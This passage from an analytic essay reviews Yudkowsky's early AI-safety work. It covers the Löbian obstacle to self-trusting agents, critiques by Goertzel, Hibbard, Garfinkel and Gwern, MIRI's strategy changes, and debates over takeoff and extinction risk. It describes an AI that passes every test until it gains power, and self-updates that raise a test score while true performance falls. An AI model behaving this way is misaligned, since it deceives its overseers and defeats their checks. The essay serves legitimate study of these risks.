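To raise that to 99.9%, the chance of damage at each step has to be about one in a million. To show this by testing, the programmers would have to watch about three million rewrites without a failure, and they would have to be able to recognize a failure. This is why the 2004 paper discusses "deductive" self-improvement, with a probability of nearly 100%. The paper lists directed evolution among the ways to wipe out the human species, because it keeps whatever performs well and guarantees nothing about its aims.

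Another, more general reason was the rule Yudkowsky adopted after he changed his mind, which he states in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." A successful test doesn't satisfy that rule, because the smile-making AI passes every test until it has the power to do something else.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can, in general, accept every genuine improvement that an AI proposes to itself and reject everything else. A check that uses bounded tests can provide guarantees, but only about the test score, and the paper constructs a series of updates that each raise that score while true performance falls. This supports Yudkowsky's distrust of testing without ruling out his alternative, a proof-based check, which can reject many good changes as long as it never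 accepts a bad one.

### The Löbian obstacle

Maintaining the invariant turned out to be harder than Yudkowsky had suggested in 2004, when he called it relatively straightforward. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* through MIRI. An agent *tiles* if it will approve a successor much like itself, which will approve another, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor. The question, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes it, is how the original agent can trust that the later ones keep goals similar to its own.

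An agent can't work out everything a smarter successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than it is. The difficulty is that the agent must therefore trust the successor's reasoning in general.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule. It knows that the successor will do something only after proving it safe. To approve the successor, it must get from "*T* proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". Write φ for the statement that the action is safe, and □φ for the statement that *T* proves φ. The agent then needs *T* to prove □φ → φ. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, says that

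$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

In words, *T* can prove that a statement is true if *T* proves it only when *T* can already prove the statement itself. If *T* could prove this about every statement, that would include 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem *T* could then prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent agent of this kind can't give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the same point about a machine that is about to edit its own code. The machine should first check that its new version will prove only true things, but it can't establish that even about its current version.

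The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor needs a still weaker one, and if each generation gives up one level of strength, an agent that starts ten levels up can approve only ten generations. An AI that is supposed to improve as it rewrites itself shouldn't get weaker each time. The 2013 tiling paper gives two constructions of an endless chain of agents in which each has a provable justification for starting the next and no agent's proof strength falls below a chosen level, so the obstacle isn't absolute. These constructions were still a long way from a usable AI. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of this line of research, said that the results so far covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as an agent that stops looking once an outcome is good enough.

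### Objections and replies

Legg objected to this order of work in 2008, warning that without a concrete design Yudkowsky would lose the race and miss things. Another commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* replied that a robust solution would have to be a proof reaching down to the hardware, since a single overflow error might raise the value the AI puts on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰, and that anyone who had such a solution would already have an AGI. That may be true of the finished work, but it doesn't address what researchers overlook before they finish. The commenter who had suggested thinking about AGI designs just to learn from them admitted that there was not yet a meaningful science of AGI to study.

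The institute's successor, MIRI, now more or less agrees with Legg's forecast about timing. MIRI (2024) concluded in its end-of-year update that research on alignment, as the problem is now called, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", at MIRI and everywhere else. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky should have started coding, because building a bad design first would not have made it safer.

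Goertzel, who had praised CFAI in 2001, attacked the institute's premise that anyone who makes progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. In his post, he called this the "Scary Idea." He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for it, so he assembled one himself from four claims. A mind picked at random is unlikely to care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them may soon go wrong. An AGI past a certain level may improve itself too fast for anyone to stop (a *hard takeoff*). A hard takeoff from a design that isn't provably Friendly probably ends in something with no respect for human life. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from these claims, but he found the first reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He thought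 a hard takeoff was very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human.

He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. It would depend on current physics, which may change, and on a precise definition of "safety", which nobody has. He suspected that any intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He preferred to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and video-game characters, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and decide what to do next based on what he learned.

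The remark about physics is weak, because engineers benefit from calculations with the same limitation. The remark about definitions is much stronger, and Yudkowsky had made the same point himself with his smiley-face example. The main worry about fragile values was that programmers would fail to build a roughly human value system in the first place, more than that such a system would drift. The two men disagreed mostly about how quickly an early AGI would advance. Goertzel's experiments are sensible if it stays at the level of a toddler while people study it, and he acknowledged that they look reckless to anyone who expects it to take off. According to Hibbard, Goertzel had already identified the speed of the Singularity as a key point in the SL4 debates of 2003.

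The institute's design guidelines called for the AI to learn what was "valid" and "good", to follow the programmers' intentions and to correct what was "mistaken". Hibbard criticized the guidelines in 2003 because he could not find rigorous definitions of these terms in them or in the matching parts of CFAI. He feared that whichever rich company or government built the AI would define the terms to suit itself. He wanted public regulation to prevent this, and objected to CFAI's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

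In 2005 Hibbard granted that the newer theory had removed this ambiguity. That was generous, since Yudkowsky introduces his definition of CEV as "poetic" and says that the procedure for extrapolating someone's wishes "does . . . something complicated" with a model of the person's brain. Hibbard's other complaints still applied. The theory ignored politics and didn't say what values would guide the AI while it was developing. He also doubted that humanity's wishes would converge. The paper's answer was that the AI should then fail visibly and safely, but this didn't satisfy him, because nothing would stop someone else from building a different AI.

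Hibbard also raised Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the planned proof. Any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and Hibbard, borrowing from the physicist Roger Penrose, inferred that an AI subject to such a proof would probably be less capable than a human. The inference is weak, because a system can miss some truths and still prove the one its designers need. But Gödel's theorem is closely related to Löb's, which does pose a problem for such proofs.

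CFAI's defenders thought Yudkowsky had discarded too much. In the thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, one reader singles out the chapter on why an AI would not resent its makers. Another values the document for its many specific suggestions, which most writing on machine ethics lacked, and thinks nobody can understand the motives for CEV without it. A third says CEV has largely made CFAI obsolete. That is true of CFAI's definition of Friendliness but much less true of its goal system, because the 2004 CEV paper contains little about how to make an AI want correction.

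### What became of the mathematics

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built communities, including the one around LessWrong. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it turned in 2013 to "Agent Foundations", the theoretical research that included the tiling work, and from 2017 to a more engineering-heavy program. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy its main objective, supported by public communication, and set out to persuade governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Hibbard had asked the institute to take politics seriously twenty years earlier, but he wanted rules for building such an AI rather than the halt MIRI now seeks.

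According to the same update, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer think humanity should attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They would rather make people smarter first, perhaps by uploading minds to computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people. One colleague disagrees in the update, arguing that research is still what MIRI does best.

The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. By December 2025, MIRI was supporting only "a small amount" of alignment research in-house (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $2.3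 million going to research, a category that by then included most of its governance work. In autumn 2026, MIRI was publishing policy memos, including a collection of Chinese statements on governing AI.

Others have continued the mathematical work. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when the agent can reason about itself, and offers two that stay consistent. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport drop the requirement that an agent prove its actions correct. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he had no positive results. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic ones for agents that maximize expected utility.

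The obstacle may not have to be overcome. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a recruitment post for the tiling research, asks whether it would be easier to keep one part of the learning algorithm fixed and let the rest of the AI become very powerful. That might make it easier to prove things about the AI's behavior, but it would also mean giving up Yudkowsky's original idea of a seed AI that could rewrite every part of itself.

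## Whether he admitted the right mistakes

In the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky blames his younger self mainly for underrating the danger of AI. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky had left out another mistake, which was believing that he knew how to build an AGI and that his small team would probably do it by about 2010.

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Yudkowsky had recently said that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought some readers were frightened mainly because of who was saying it. Garfinkel put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He wanted people to read Yudkowsky's arguments but to give Yudkowsky's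 probability no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

### The evidence

Garfinkel quotes a 2001 forecast, made in the Singularity Institute's name, that its "final-stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He leaves out the next sentence, which describes this as "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". Elsewhere Yudkowsky explained how he had arrived at a range of 2005 to 2020. His real guess was 2008 to 2015, and he moved both ends outward until anything earlier or later seemed unlikely, but the wider range was still wrong.

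Yudkowsky had technical reasons for his optimism. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had proposed starting a whole AI industry, but after the institute was founded he added a note that this might be unnecessary. In January 2001, he explained on a mailing list why he no longer pictured the Singularity as far off. He had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also decided that the job needed much less computing power than he had thought. He reasoned that because neurons are so slow, the brain uses its huge parallelism mostly for work that a fast processor could do one step at a time. This cut his estimate for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁷ operations per second to 10¹³ or 10¹⁴.

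Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked where the design, the staffing plan and the evidence were. Yudkowsky replied that he had only said he *thought* he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. Garfinkel doesn't cite this exchange, but it supports his argument better than the forecast does, because a date can be wrong for many reasons and here Yudkowsky says he thought he knew how to do it.

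Garfinkel's next example is Flare, a programming language that the Singularity Institute launched in July 2001. *Goals of Flare* (2001) says its designers expected to solve problems with it that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". They planned to store programs as XML, a format for labeled, nested data, so that a program could inspect, annotate and rewrite its own code. In KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky called existing tools for AI "inadequate". Garfinkel wasn't sure that Yudkowsky wrote the grander claims, but the Flare Project website lists him under specifications and architecture. Whoever wrote them was promising to outdo LISP, which he called the traditional king of self-modifying languages, while admitting that he had no experience with it.

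The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The cancellation is good evidence of overselling but weak evidence about Yudkowsky's theory of AI, because the same Flare document estimates that at least nine-tenths of the work on a self-improving AI is cognitive science and has very little to do with programming languages.

The last example is LOGI, together with the 2005 hiring document that relied on its successor. The document matters because he wrote it at 25, about two years after the period he describes as his awakening.

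Garfinkel acknowledged that he hadn't properly read LOGI, that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He thought there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something. After a long discussion, he added that his central thesis was under-supported, because he had listed reasons to trust Yudkowsky less without weighing them against the obvious reasons to trust him more, such as the years he had spent on the problem and the arguments he had originated. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions.

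### Was LOGI wrong, or only unused?

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who had followed Yudkowsky's work on SL4 since about 2003, agreed with him about Flare, whose premise he had found ludicrous at the time, but not about LOGI. He argued that LOGI isn't wrong just because it looks nothing like deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Yudkowsky never denied that deep learning or simulated evolution could produce an AGI, but he said that they would be extremely dangerous when they did, and that only rigorous proof could make a self-modifying AI safe enough. Gwern thought anyone attempting such a proof would have to deal with the issues LOGI raises. His example was how to describe human values to an AI without fixing them in a reward function that nobody can change afterward, a problem that still had no decent solution.

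That problem is real, but it applies much more to CFAI than to LOGI, which is about how a mind works. Gwern's defense also leaves part of the criticism unanswered, because Yudkowsky did say that his own methods would succeed, even if he never said that other methods would fail.

Garfinkel answered that nothing significant had been built on LOGI in the decade and a half since, and that he saw no sign of a promising path that was merely slower than deep learning. He also had the impression that Yudkowsky once thought logical and Bayesian methods were more powerful than deep learning, as well as safer, but he was inclined to trust Gwern on this because Gwern had read more of the old material.

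An unused theory can still be right, so LOGI should also be compared with how developers built the most capable systems. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described the method in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said early language models began to generalize only when developers trained them on a broad scrape of the internet. He recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it to do. Developers are now taking the same broad approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. They started with math competitions, moved on to code, and are adding many other kinds of task.

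LOGI's programmers would instead have built the AI's senses by hand and taught it concepts one lesson at a time. LOGI had mocked the hope for one simple principle behind intelligence, and training a general-purpose network on enormous amounts of data comes closer to that hope than to Yudkowsky's alternative. A trained network may well develop specialized parts, so LOGI could still be partly right about what a mind contains, but it was wrong about how much of that the programmers would have to understand and supply. None of this proves that an AI built to LOGI's plan would have failed, since nobody built one.

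Gwern also argued that deep learning vindicates what Yudkowsky told the economist Robin Hanson in a debate that began in November 2008. A few dozen lines of code can describe a very general architecture, small changes to it can greatly affect what it can do, and a single model can take over whole fields of research. This is a reasonable defense of Yudkowsky's position in 2008, but it doesn't support LOGI, which had said that intelligence needs many specialized parts.

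Gwern's description also includes orders of magnitude more computing power, which was closer to Hanson's side of the debate. Garfinkel credits Hanson with stressing computing power and data, but notes that Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to build up an AI's knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky had pointed out that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the design of a mind can be compact, and Garfinkel found that plausible. But a short program can still need enormous computing power, and insight might not be the bottleneck.

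The 2001 estimate shows the difference. Take a training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly what the largest models needed in 2023. On a machine with the higher of Yudkowsky's two figures, 10¹⁴ operations per second, it would take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{14}} = 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3{,}200\ \text{years}$$

Yudkowsky was estimating the computing power needed to run a mind, and his figure for that may not be far off. He left out the computing power needed to train one because he expected to design most of what training now provides.

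### What he has conceded

Garfinkel based his account of the 2008 essays on memory and a quick rereading, and it is a little too harsh. He says that Yudkowsky used them to explain why he was slow to worry about AI, and that he mainly faulted his plans for neglecting safety. That is true of most of the essays' content. But Yudkowsky also admits there that he had kept LOGI close to the human mind because he didn't understand intelligence well enough to design anything else. Both this admission and his later remark that LOGI was "out the window" are concessions about capability.

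Yudkowsky found that he could feel sure of a design without understanding the problem, and the only practical lesson he drew was not to build anything until he knew it was safe. He could also have concluded that he should trust his own sense of how AGI would be built less, but he doesn't say so in the 2008 essays. Although he had given up his own design by the time of his debate with Hanson, he still expected AGI to come from something like "a brain in a box in a basement", with a small team having a few deep insights and writing a program smart enough to reprogram itself.

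Garfinkel also said he could find no place where Yudkowsky acknowledged his early timelines, but added that he might have missed one. A commenter then quoted an already published dialogue in which Yudkowsky brings up "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, who in 1999 had called 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to take off. Yudkowsky says that hardly anyone in 1999 put probabilities on such forecasts, and that the futurist had a promising future partly because he let himself be "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". He also refuses to argue that his own error means nobody else can do better.

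Yudkowsky has publicly admitted to a bad forecast, but he chose the milder of two. His 2001 forecast, made after he had decided that he knew how to build AI, put the most likely date at least ten years earlier than the forecast he admitted to. He was born in September 1979, so he was no longer a teenager in 2001.

The same commenter argued against Garfinkel that several of the post's other examples, including the sudden takeoff of a self-improving AI, are views Yudkowsky still holds. A critic can say those views are wrong but can't fairly complain that he hasn't admitted they were mistakes. This is right, and it limits the charge to two things he no longer believes, the 2001 forecast and the plan to build an AGI on LOGI's successor.

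### Do the old errors count against him now?

The commenter thought Yudkowsky's early errors were irrelevant because he had disowned them dozens of times. The commenter compared holding them against him to digging up someone's high-school essays, and added that people could do this only because he had been honest enough to publish. Garfinkel replied that very few teenagers and people in their early twenties decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organization to prevent it. He was thinking of Yudkowsky's 1999 belief that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity, which resembles Yudkowsky's present belief about AI much more closely than an ordinary youthful opinion would. The disavowal is also incomplete, because neither version of the notice on Yudkowsky's homepage covers the 2005 hiring document.

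Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had a better reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. He thought the main reason to defer to anyone on such questions was to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that over the previous decade the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views.

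Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. In answer to Gwern, he imagined someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their estimates, though not to 50%. The person might have had a valuable insight that others had missed, but 50% might still have been far too high.

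Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, explained why the probability of an AI catastrophe matters to people deciding how to spend money. Work to stop a pandemic from wiping out humanity is only useful if AI doesn't do so first. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, the value of that work is halved. At 95%, which one participant guessed was Yudkowsky's real estimate, the value falls to a twentieth, and at 99.99% it falls to a ten-thousandth. Ngo answered that people should divide their resources among the serious worldviews and spend each share on what is most important according to that worldview, rather than adopt anyone's numbers one at a time. The exact probabilities would then matter less. Shah thought the size of each share would still matter a great deal, and a person's track record is an obvious basis for setting it.

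The debate revived in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes their claim that the major AI companies are working toward a machine that outdoes people at every task, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. Some critics complained that the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. Others called it overconfident, and one defender replied that it argues for a claim about what would happen without telling readers how sure of it to be.

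Another defender borrowed a comparison that Yudkowsky has long used himself. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict the middle of the game but can be confident of losing. By this reasoning, Yudkowsky could have been wrong in 2001 and 2005 about when AGI would arrive, who would build it and how, and still be right about the outcome. The comparison does separate how AGI develops from how it ends, but people are sure that Stockfish will win because they have watched it win many games, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's confidence about the outcome must rest on his theoretical judgment, and LOGI is one case where that judgment failed.

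LOGI and CFAI both assumed that programmers would design the AI and choose its goals. With deep learning, companies instead choose a training process, and they don't know exactly what goals it will produce. According to a defender of the book, this extra step made Yudkowsky more pessimistic. So his failure to foresee how AI would be built is not in itself a reason to think AI is safer than he says.

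It is a better reason to doubt him on how suddenly AGI will arrive. In 2026, a critic reviewing Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers noted that he had expected many of them to appear after a sharp jump in ability, and that no such jump had come, even though developers were already using AI heavily in AI research. Someone replied that people still had to supervise the research closely, so it was too early to expect a jump. Another commenter recalled thinking, around 2018, that it was "completely implausible" for a seed AI to improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed, and said that deferring to the institute's writings would have led to bad predictions. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say he meant only that such rapid improvement could happen. That fits some of his writing better than it fits the basement scenario, which he told Hanson was how he tended to picture it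 happening.
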